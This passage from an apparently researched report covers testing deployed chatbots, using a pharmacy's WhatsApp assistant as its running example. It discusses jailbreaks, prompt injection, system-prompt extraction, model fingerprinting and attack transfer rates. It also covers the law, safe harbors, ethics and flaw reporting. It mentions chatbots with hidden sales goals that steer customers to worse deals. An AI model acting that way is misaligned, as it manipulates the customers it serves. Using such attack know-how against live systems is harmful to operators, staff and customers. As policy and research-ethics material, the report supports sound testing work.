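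Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the questions in four languages. Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was roughly 30% in all four languages. The first round was automated and the second manual, which might explain a small difference but is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. The change that made blocking consistent across languages also removed most of the protection, and the researchers discovered it only by chance.

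Those differences arose in a filter. A bot's tools can also cause them, even within a single language, as Rufus showed by making errors when a question left out "is". Harvey and colleagues produced their dialect questions with software that applies linguists' rules, so the 69% error rate may not hold for questions from real speakers. It is still a reason to test the pharmacy's assistant with messages as customers type them, including misspelt ones.

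### Which findings transfer

The table covers each kind of transfer, with the condition that matters most for a messaging bot.

| Transfer | What carries over | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the API to the provider's chat app | Large differences in ability between models, but not close rankings or behaviour in long conversations | The same model version on both routes, which outsiders cannot confirm | Wang and colleagues: seven systems; Kirgis and colleagues: 56 conversations |
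| From a copy to the live bot | Possibly the tone and how often the bot is unsure, but not faults in missing tools or filters | A known model and system prompt, and a check on the live bot | Harvey and colleagues: one bot and one measure |
| From a robust model to a weaker one | Many attacks | Several tries, because attacks often fail on a rerun | Dziemian and colleagues: 44% to 81% of 44 attacks |
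| From a weak model to a robust one | Very little | None known | Dziemian and colleagues: 0% to 1% on two Claude models |
| Between models of one family | Some attacks, at a reduced rate | Closely related versions | *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*; *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| From one date to a later one | Results, until the provider or operator changes something | A fixed model version, and control questions repeated on both dates | Chauvin and colleagues: 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints; Kirgis and colleagues: one reversal |
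| From one language or dialect to another | Neither refusal rates nor accuracy, reliably | A separate test in each language that customers use | Stanusch and colleagues: Copilot in ten languages; Harvey and colleagues: Rufus in six varieties of English |

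## What the law and the terms of service allow

A tester who compares a copy with the live bot has to send messages to someone else's system, sometimes from several phone numbers and sometimes with hostile content. This may be a crime, breach a contract, or get the tester banned, but often not all three. For example, an American who opens a second WhatsApp account under a pseudonym to get a fresh conversation with the pharmacy's assistant probably commits no federal crime. But the tester may breach WhatsApp's terms, and WhatsApp can close both accounts whether or not it could win a lawsuit.

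### Four companies and their terms

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A WhatsApp customer has accepted WhatsApp's terms, and perhaps the pharmacy's if the pharmacy displayed them. The customer normally has no agreement with the bot-building service or the model provider.

| Company | Who has accepted its terms | What it can do about a tester |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The tester and the pharmacy | Ban the tester's account, or sue for breach of contract |
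| The pharmacy | The tester, if the pharmacy displayed its terms | Block the tester, or sue if the tester accepted the terms |
| The bot-building service | The pharmacy | Block the tester's messages, or suspend the pharmacy's bot |
| The model provider | The pharmacy or the bot-building service | Suspend the account through which the messages arrive |

WhatsApp's terms have long prohibited reverse engineering the service and creating accounts by automated means. Telegram's user terms have traditionally been a short list of prohibited uses, such as spam and scams. Typing questions into a chat and reading the answers is not obviously reverse engineering of WhatsApp, but using software to control an ordinary account generally breaks its rules. Testing by hand is therefore less risky than automating the conversation.

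Model providers' terms are much more restrictive about hostile testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safety limits. These companies' usage policies generally also prohibited attempts to produce many kinds of legal but undesirable output.

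A customer of the pharmacy has not agreed to the model provider's terms, but the pharmacy or its bot-building service has. If a tester sends the assistant fifty jailbreak prompts, they reach the provider through the pharmacy's account. The provider may suspend that account, and the pharmacy would then lose its assistant, even though the tester broke no agreement with the provider. A tester who also queries the provider's model directly, to fingerprint the bot or build a copy of it, has accepted the provider's terms and can lose their own account too.

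The pharmacy's permission does not waive the other companies' terms, and a model provider cannot give permission for the pharmacy. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, raised this point with the U.S. Copyright Office, describing model owners that take part in a research programme while the companies running the model on their own platforms do not.

### Unauthorised access in the United States

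The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this covered people who were allowed to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use that database. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. The Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can.

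Federal prosecutors mostly follow the technical reading. Under the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual, last updated in May 2022, they will charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knowingly entered one that was closed to them. Breaking the terms of a public web service is not enough. The department gives invented accounts on housing websites and pseudonyms on social networks as examples of conduct that may breach a contract without ending a person's authorization.

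Authorization ends if the owner expressly withdraws it, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company collecting data from Facebook with users' consent could no longer rely on that consent to make its access lawful once Facebook had told it to stop. If Meta sent a tester such a letter, the pharmacy's permission might not protect the tester's further use of WhatsApp. It is less clear whether an unexplained automatic ban counts as an express withdrawal.

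The pharmacy invites anyone on WhatsApp to message its assistant, so it would be hard to call ordinary questions unauthorised access, however many someone sent. Deliberately putting the bot out of service with a flood of messages could fall under another part of the Act, which covers damage to a computer. Jailbreaking the assistant into writing an offensive poem would also be an odd basis for an access charge, because prosecutors have to show that the defendant entered a computer to obtain or alter information stored there, whereas the model generates the poem in response to the prompt.

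Getting the assistant to reveal another customer's order is far more legally risky. The Department of Justice gives a very similar example of a case it could bring, in which a person authorized to use only their own account on a shared service opens someone else's.

System prompts are a harder case. The pharmacy stores the prompt and does not show it to customers, which makes it look like a closed area. But the model receives the prompt with every message, and often the only barrier is an instruction not to repeat it. No court appears to have decided whether such an instruction closes off part of a computer as a password does. Under the department's policy, technology intended to limit access can be evidence that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised, even if the technology failed. A prosecutor could argue that the instruction is such technology.

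Under the policy, prosecutors should decline to charge even someone who has broken the Act if the evidence shows good-faith security research. Such research means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy formalized the department's longstanding informal position, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*.

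The policy does not give testers immunity. By its own terms, it creates no right that a defendant can enforce, and the department can change it. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. It also does not affect civil claims under the Act, as Mondaq points out, so a company can still sue.

A company that sues will usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. At a hypothetical ten cents each, the 2,400 replies in the earlier example about Sunday opening would cost the pharmacy $240, and it is doubtful whether message fees count as a loss. Investigating a suspected break-in does count, and could easily cost more than $5,000. If a tester sends hostile messages without warning, most of the loss may therefore come from the alarmed operator's investigation.

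### Jailbreak prompts under copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, several groups of researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported an exemption for research into bias and other faults in AI systems.

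In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended against the proposed exemption because she concluded that the research described did not appear to violate section 1201, a finding that mostly favoured the researchers. She considered three practices.

1. **Opening a new account after a ban.** A login system is a genuine access control, but someone who opens a new account has valid credentials. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention. Breaking into the login system would be different.
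2. **Avoiding limits on how often a user can send requests.** Such limits require users to refrain from doing something, whereas an access control requires them to supply something, such as a password. One of the methods that the researchers mentioned was simply to wait longer between requests, which OpenAI's own documentation recommends.
3. **Using jailbreak prompts.** Filters, system prompts and safety training do not require users to supply anything to gain access, and an almost unlimited variety of messages gets past them. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other message.

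The Register of Copyrights added that she was not endorsing the creation of new accounts after a ban, only finding that section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act does not cover it. A tester who opened a new account after receiving a cease-and-desist letter could avoid liability under section 1201 and still face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency the Register consults on exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits. But it argued that using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt does circumvent a technological measure if developers have trained the model not to disclose it. The Register was not persuaded, and the Librarian adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*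 (2024). Courts do not have to follow either view, and none appears to have ruled on jailbreak prompts under section 1201. Someone who asks the pharmacy's assistant for medical advice it should refuse therefore faces less legal risk than someone who extracts its system prompt.

The agencies also disagreed about whether section 1201 deters research. The Register wanted examples of projects that researchers had dropped because of the law, and found none. There was evidence of account bans, however. Researchers who tested Baidu's Ernie chatbot had to limit their experiments because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. The image service Midjourney banned an artist who had shown that it reproduced copyrighted images. When he opened two more accounts to finish the work, Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. But it did not threaten him with a section 1201 claim, and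 several other teams had published jailbreak studies of ChatGPT and similar systems without apparent trouble.

This is good evidence that account bans are a more immediate problem than section 1201. It is weaker evidence that the law deters nobody, because researchers who drop an idea on a lawyer's advice rarely publish a paper about it. The Register also worried that people might take an unnecessary exemption to mean that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

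The next round has begun, and on 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office grouped the new proposals into ten classes and announced that the Register would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Any renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

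### Security flaws and other kinds of failure

A tester may want to know whether the pharmacy's assistant gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect, or whether it can be talked into discussing self-harm. Neither problem is a security flaw in the usual sense, so the Justice Department's promise may not apply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that legal protections and companies' disclosure policies often do not cover research into discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and similar problems.

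In January 2026 the Justice Department had still not explained how its policy applies to AI, although HackerOne had asked it for guidance. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

The gap matters less for the simplest tests, because a researcher who sends a pharmacy's bot the same question about opening hours in six dialects is using it as intended and hardly needs a defence to a charge of unauthorised access. It matters more when testers use jailbreaks to look for harmful content, or continue after the operator has told them to stop. A security researcher who did that could at least point to the department's policy, while someone measuring bias would have to argue that bias is a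 security flaw or rely on a prosecutor's discretion.

Some tests find both a security flaw and a difference in how the bot treats languages. For example, a customer might be able to get the assistant to reveal private orders by writing in a particular language. The tester is better protected for finding the security flaw than for finding the language difference, even though the same messages expose both.

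### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if nobody entitled to control it has consented. The Act has no defence for good-faith research.

The pharmacy clearly consents to questions about Sunday opening. It is unclear whether that consent covers a message designed to make the assistant reveal its instructions, and no British court appears to have decided the question. A tester can avoid the doubt by getting written consent from whoever is entitled to give it. The pharmacy can authorise access to its own data and server, but not to data that the bot-building service holds for other clients.

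Researchers may still face legal risk when an organization invites them to report flaws. The Home Office lets researchers report security problems in its systems through HackerOne. Experts cited in Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks* say these researchers could still be prosecuted under the Act, even if they follow the department's instructions.

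Reform has moved slowly. In January 2026, the CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) argued to Parliament that the Act criminalises research that protects the country's systems. On 24 February, in a House of Commons committee, the Conservative opposition proposed requiring the government to review the need for a research defence within a year of the bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

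The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, announced an overhaul of the Act through a National Security Bill. *Britain Is Finally Giving Security Researchers the Legal Cover* (Zukas, 2026) seems too optimistic in reporting that the reform would create a public-interest defence. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record the same month that the proposal was "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for. Computer Weekly also reported that CyberUp was still pressing for a public-interest defence as the test of the bill, which suggests that the government had not offered one.

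According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research law, the reform clause was still "live" in early September. A tester in Britain should assume the 1990 offence applies in full until a new defence takes effect, then check whether that defence covers academics who study bias or only security professionals.

### National laws in the European Union

A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires EU countries to criminalise intentional access "without right" where the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Countries may go further in their own criminal laws, so the same message to the pharmacy's assistant could be lawful in one country and an offence in another. It is also unsettled whether a system prompt's instruction not to disclose information is a security measure.

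Some countries protect researchers by statute. Belgium has done so since February 2023. Among other conditions, researchers there must act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity authority. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025.

Latvia may follow. On 29 July 2026 its defence ministry opened a consultation on a law that would let researchers probe the systems of essential and important service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. *Policy Pulse* quotes the draft as allowing access to data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". The newsletter describes the draft as protecting outcomes rather than intent, which could help an honest tester because it is easier to prove which data one opened than what one intended. But a tester would first have to find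 out whether the law covered the pharmacy chain, and a study of biased answers would not obviously count as vulnerability discovery.

According to *Policy Pulse*, a German draft law would require the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, to pass previously unknown flaws to the BND, the foreign intelligence service. This might discourage people from reporting flaws.

National protections also apply only in the country that grants them. If a tester in Brussels probes the chatbot of a pharmacy in Riga, and the model runs on a server in Virginia, three countries' laws could apply. A Belgian defence does not prevent an American company from suing in the United States.

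### When a reply contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a tester who has committed no computer crime. If the chatbot answers a question about one order with another customer's name, telephone number and prescription, a tester who keeps a screenshot is processing personal data. Some of that data is about health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The exemption for purely personal activities would not normally cover a study the tester plans to publish.

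A tester working without permission would probably be a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs a legal basis for using the data, must keep only what the purpose requires, and must store it securely. Health data needs an additional justification. National laws can relax some of these rules for scientific research and journalism, but the tester still needs safeguards. For most purposes, the tester could record that the bot disclosed a stranger's prescription and delete the name and the medicine.

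A tester the pharmacy has commissioned is more likely to be a processor, which handles data on the pharmacy's instructions. The two then need a contract that covers what data the tester may record and when to delete it. This is another reason to settle the arrangements in writing before the first message.

Showing one customer's prescription to another person is normally a personal data breach, which the pharmacy must report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An agreement with the tester might reduce the risk, because the pharmacy would know who had received the data and that the person would delete it. HackerOne argues that a clear statement authorising research may help an organisation distinguish a test from a reportable breach "under some privacy laws", but does not say that the GDPR is one of them.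 The pharmacy would still have to find out whether the bot had made the same mistake with ordinary customers.

Britain has similar rules, and also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controller's consent. A tester who extracted another customer's record to expose a serious fault might be able to use that offence's public-interest defence, but the Computer Misuse Act has no such defence.

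### The argument for a safe harbor

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people for good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for that research. Both would cover research on every kind of undesirable output that the company's terms prohibited, including bias and harmful content. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

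The technical promise matters because a company can ban someone without going to court. Researchers who depend on an account for their other work may avoid a risky study even if no company would sue. Longpre and colleagues also reported hearing, in informal discussions with others in the field, that researchers chose milder problems to study and sometimes told only close contacts about serious findings. These effects are plausible, but the people describing them had an interest in the proposal and did not measure how common the effects were.

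The main worry is that bad actors would claim to be researchers. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight of the researchers replied that a company would grant protection only after the fact, to people who could show that they had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. This is a good answer where lawsuits are concerned, because someone who planned to sell stolen records would fail the test, and the risk of being sued for breach of contract probably never deterred them much.

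The reply works less well for bans. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the company has to decide quickly whether to block the account, before anyone can review the user's conduct. Under the proposal, universities or charities could vouch for researchers in advance, or companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals. Vouching makes impersonation harder but favours people with the right connections, a complaint also made about companies' existing access programmes. Appeals let the company stop possible abuse first, but this interrupts honest studies. Appeals seem fairer for most researchers, provided that the company answers within days.

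Neither arrangement fits the pharmacy's assistant well. The model provider sees messages from the pharmacy's account and may not know that a tester exists. Even if the provider promised not to suspend the tester's own API account, it could still suspend the pharmacy's.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, permitted stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected security research in 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute post, however, they reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could follow every written rule and still lose the protection.

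*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that none of the seven major developers reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Over a year earlier, many leading companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Programmes for selected researchers do not fill the gap. OpenAI commissions work from a network of vetted testers, some of whom take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, but membership would not entitle them to test another company's bot, such as a pharmacy's.

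Some newer safe harbors, such as IBM's (2025), still cover only testing for security flaws. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quoted it in January 2026, lets researchers do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability may exist. That limit is sensible for a flaw that exposes customers' data, which one example can prove, but it is poorly suited to measuring a failure rate, which takes many trials. Anthropic also asks researchers to notify it before publishing anything about a flaw, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

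The broadest template so far is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) introduced on 20 January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The organisation also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. The template covers unwanted outputs and ways around safety limits as well as conventional security flaws, so it includes some research that the Justice Department's policy may leave out.

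HackerOne's template answers several complaints about earlier policies, though the company sells testing programmes and gains if more companies invite researchers in. According to HackerOne's documentation, an organisation using the template should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. This is fairer than "sole discretion", although common practice is much better established for break-ins than for chatbots that give bad advice.

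New HackerOne programmes get the company's older safe harbor for security research automatically, but the AI version is opt-in. Adopting it does not widen a programme's scope, so if the pharmacy lists only its website, the WhatsApp assistant remains out of scope. The AI version also covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. The pharmacy controls its system prompt, its documents and perhaps its server, but not WhatsApp and usually not the model.

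GitHub's programme deals with part of this problem. Before GitHub passes details of a flaw to another affected company, it gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. But this protection comes only when the researcher reports the flaw, which may be weeks after they sent the messages that broke the other company's terms.

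| Promise | Who makes it | What it covers | Who can still act against the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Security research | Companies in civil court, state prosecutors, other countries |
| OpenAI's extended safe harbor, 2024 | OpenAI | Research on its models' vulnerabilities, and academic safety research | The operator, the bot-building service, the messaging platform |
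| IBM's safe harbor, 2025 | IBM | Security research | Every other company involved |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor, 2026 | Each organisation that adopts it | AI research on its own systems, within the programme's scope | Suppliers and platforms that have not adopted it |
| GitHub's commitment on shared reports | GitHub, and each company that agrees to GitHub's condition | Flaws that also affect another company | Companies that have not agreed |

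To protect a tester properly, a pharmacy would have to give its own permission and get permission from other companies. It could adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor, list the WhatsApp assistant as in scope, and ask its bot-building service and model provider to agree in writing to the planned messages. Meta is the least likely to sign an agreement for a single test, so the tester should use a phone number they can do without.

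## Harm to others, research ethics and reporting

Even legal testing can cost other people money, waste their time or invade their privacy. Most of them will never learn about the test, so they cannot object to it.

### What a test can cost other people

The operator pays for each reply, and a small operator may have little budget for them. In the spot check by Kaya and colleagues, 13 of the 37 website chatbots that were visible but broken had run out of OpenAI quota. Suppose a shop pays one cent in model fees per reply and has $20 of prepaid credit. A tester who wants 2,400 replies would use up the credit after 2,000, and customers would then get error messages until the owner noticed.

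If the bot hands a chat over to staff, the test also takes up their time. A pharmacist who reads a message about an overdose cannot know that a researcher wrote it, and may call an ambulance or spend half an hour trying to help. Kirchner and colleagues began their tests of company chats with a note to any human reader. A similar note would reassure the pharmacist, but the model would also read it and might answer differently.

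Customers can lose privacy even if the tester never asks about them. Kaya and colleagues came across live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer-service conversations. Customers can also lose access to a service, particularly if the bot has tools. A test message to a text-only bot leaves little more than a log entry, but a bot with tools can act on it. If a tester books a flu vaccination to see whether a pharmacy's assistant asks the right questions, nobody else can book that appointment, and cancelling it the next day does not help a customer who has already gone elsewhere.

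Some website owners had connected their own tools, whose descriptions suggested that they could look up orders, query databases, recover passwords or write emails. Testing password recovery could send a confusing message to a real customer. In the replication by Kaya and colleagues, the misused notification tool posted to a channel that a whole organisation could read. On a live bot, the same test would have posted a suspicious link where every employee could see it.

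Testers on WhatsApp have no browser data to show them which tools a bot can use, so they may discover a tool only by triggering it. The safest course is to assume that the bot can do whatever it offers to do, and to avoid requesting any action that would have real consequences. This leaves the riskiest functions untested unless the operator provides a test account.

A tester can also do harm by telling people about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. One interviewee was shown a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and explained how to attack it without sending anything to the site themselves. The person who had shown them the site then carried out the attack, and the site began to produce pictures of beheadings.

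The same interviewee saw little harm in a rude reply that only the person who provoked it would see. On this view, the harm depends on whether anyone else sees the output. This rule is useful for testing the pharmacy's assistant, provided that "anyone else" includes the pharmacist who takes over the chat and the employee who reads the logs.

### How published studies limited the harm

Researchers have taken quite different precautions, partly because they tested different kinds of systems.

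| Study | What the researchers tested | Main precautions | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Applications they had built | Kept all tests on systems they controlled | No harm to live services, but no evidence about them either |
| Kaya and colleagues | Live chatbots on other people's websites | Gave contact details and an opt-out, used temporary sessions, triggered no tools, and asked each shop's bot at most five questions about reviews | Model fees for the owners, and entries in their logs |
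| Harvey and colleagues | Amazon's shopping assistant | Chose a low-stakes service, used questions that Amazon suggested, and did not seek private data | A small load on the service |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chat websites | Sent at most 150 queries every three hours, and paused for two hours after reaching a provider's limit | A possible breach of terms that restrict automation |
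| *Penny for Your Prompts* | AI chat websites | Used two dedicated accounts, sent few messages, and recorded only traffic from their own sessions | A small load on the services |

Precautions that suit one system may not suit another. At 150 queries every three hours, a tester could send 1,200 a day. That is negligible for ChatGPT, which receives billions of prompts daily, but six times the normal traffic of a pharmacy bot that handles 200 messages a day. A rate limit also does not cap the total number of messages. With 1,458 test questions, seven systems and five runs, Wang and colleagues' design called for about 51,000 messages to the chat websites. Spread over more than two months, these were unlikely to overload anyone, but a small operator would still have had to pay for them.

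Kaya and colleagues spread a much smaller burden over many more people. They tried to collect system prompts from 300 websites that ran the same plugin, and each owner paid for only a few replies. They chose this plugin partly because its developer invited security research through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report flaws. But the website owners had not invited it, and the researchers did not ask them first, although some may have considered their prompts confidential. The researchers kept the collected data within their team.

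The opt-out probably helped owners less than it seems to, because many may not have known about it. The researchers put their contact details in a header sent with each request, and published a page about the study at the internet address the requests came from. An engineer could have found both by examining the server's records, but a shop owner who looked only at the chatbot's dashboard would probably have seen some odd messages with no explanation. Even owners who found the details could opt out only after their chatbot had received the first message.

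WhatsApp has no such header, so testers could instead identify themselves in the chat at the end of the test, when the information can no longer affect the answers. They could say what the test was for, which phone number it used and how to have the data deleted. The owner could then at least exclude the conversation from customer statistics.

Pasquini and colleagues ask anyone who uses LLMmap to get the owner's explicit permission, because fingerprinting without it could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. They also published the tool, so people who ignore the request can still use it. They acknowledged that attackers could benefit from knowing which model a bot uses, but judged that helping developers find weaknesses was worth the risk. Wang and colleagues also released their software for querying chat websites, with guidance on rate limits, terms of service and sensitive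 data. In both cases, the precautions constrain the original researchers much more than people who download the code.

### Consent and the public interest

One argument for always asking the operator first is fairness, since the pharmacy pays for the test, its staff may have to deal with it, and its customers bear the risk if something goes wrong. Asking first also lets the pharmacy prepare, for example by switching the booking tool to a dummy calendar, and check the tester's conclusions afterwards.

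The main objection is that the operator may be the source of the harm. Jiang and colleagues, who studied chatbots with hidden sales goals, point out that the operator of such a chatbot is the system's owner, and that the chatbot harms customers through fluent advice. They cite an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, 11% of which used manipulative designs. A company that steers customers towards worse deals has a strong incentive to refuse a test, or to change the bot temporarily.

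Refusals by operators would also distort surveys. Suppose a fifth of shop bots push customers towards worse deals. If 20% of those bots' operators agree to a test, compared with 60% of other operators, only about 8% of the bots tested will have the fault. Even if every test were accurate, the survey result would be less than half the true rate.

The same problem arises with chatbots run by public bodies. Harvey and colleagues mention that New York City's chatbot wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Workers had a strong interest in someone finding this error, whether or not the city wanted the chatbot tested. The researchers also argue that independent auditors are better placed to publish their findings, and that publication helps hold operators accountable. They add that an audit does not guarantee consequences.

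Defenders of consent can reasonably reply that most research on live bots does not begin with a suspicion about anyone. Nobody had accused the 300 website owners of misconduct, and the research question was about the plugin. Testers also judge the public interest in their own favour, and many teams can do so at once. If fifty groups each decide that a hundred messages to the pharmacy are harmless, the pharmacy receives 5,000. Defenders can add that researchers could answer many technical questions by testing a copy of the bot, without burdening anyone else.

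Testing a copy of the bot is only a partial substitute for testing the live one, because it misses faults in any filters or tools that the tester cannot reproduce. Someone has to test the live bot to learn what customers receive.

Whether a tester needs consent should probably depend on what the messages do. A few dozen ordinary questions, such as whether the assistant understands a dialect, burden the pharmacy no more than a talkative customer would, and requiring consent for them would mostly protect bad operators. Booking appointments, trying to obtain other people's records or sending thousands of messages burdens people who have not agreed to it. A tester should have consent for these, and a dummy account where possible.

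Some cases are less clear-cut. A tester can check whether the assistant will give a dangerous dose by sending a single message, and the public has a strong interest in the answer, but the message could alarm a pharmacist who sees it. The tester could reduce that risk by asking about a hypothetical person and stopping as soon as a human joins. Outside review would help, because testers are poor judges of when their own work deserves an exception. University ethics boards are the obvious choice, but a board that normally reviews research on people may treat a chatbot as software and overlook the staff behind it.

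### What interviews with red teamers reveal

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so their findings are now mostly of historical interest. Few companies had formal red teams then, and the interviewees did not agree on a name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred terms such as alchemy or spellcasting.

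Most participants took part out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what could happen if nobody showed the public how easily the models failed. Some did it for their job or hoped it would get them one, and many mentioned the attention a good example brought on social media. A typical attempt took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

By their own account, none of the interviewees wanted to do harm. The researchers made this absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming, but their sample was very unlikely to reveal any, because they recruited people who openly shared their results online and then asked those people to suggest others. They acknowledge that someone with criminal aims would be unlikely to say so. They approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. One of the interviewees later helped to analyse the data.

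The pharmacy pays the same for a message whether its sender is curious, worried or malicious. Another finding, which may matter more in practice, is that most interviewees had no organised way of recording their prompts and the models' replies, although many thought they should. Without such a record, a tester cannot tell the pharmacy how often a fault occurred, or show that it happened at all.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who work in or close to red teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. The interviewees described resistance and inertia in their organisations, and risks to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. This supports testing live products, since some faults escape the company's own checks.

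For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate the hostile prompt sets that red teams use. They found that the interviewees' ideas of risk tended to leave out who the user is, where the system runs and how a conversation develops. Someone who pastes a standard set of hostile prompts into the pharmacy's chat may therefore upset a pharmacist and still learn little about how the assistant fails customers.

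Neither study is a survey of people who test other companies' chatbots without permission. The number of such people and how they decide what is acceptable remain unknown.

Red teaming can also harm the testers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants tested a model for prejudice against groups they belonged to. Their distress rose and their regard for their own group fell, although their personal self-esteem held steady. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment for red teamers and "de-roling", in which they deliberately step out of the hostile character after each session. Unlike these participants, a pharmacist who opens a chat and finds the same material has had no warning.

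### Finding someone to report to

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The tester may not know which layer is at fault, and so has to decide where to report the error before knowing who can fix it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Model developers told the researchers that a report needs to include the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A WhatsApp customer can supply the last two. Fingerprinting might suggest which model it is, but it is least reliable for versions, and a wrong match could send the report to the wrong company. Four of the 12 systems accept only reports about products of the company that runs them, so a tester who cannot identify the model may be unable to use them.

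The reporting forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The experts who receive reports also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the forms included that question.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The companies that did address AI flaws were much more open to reports of some kinds than of others.

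| Kind of flaw | Share of policies that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| False statements by the model | 17% |

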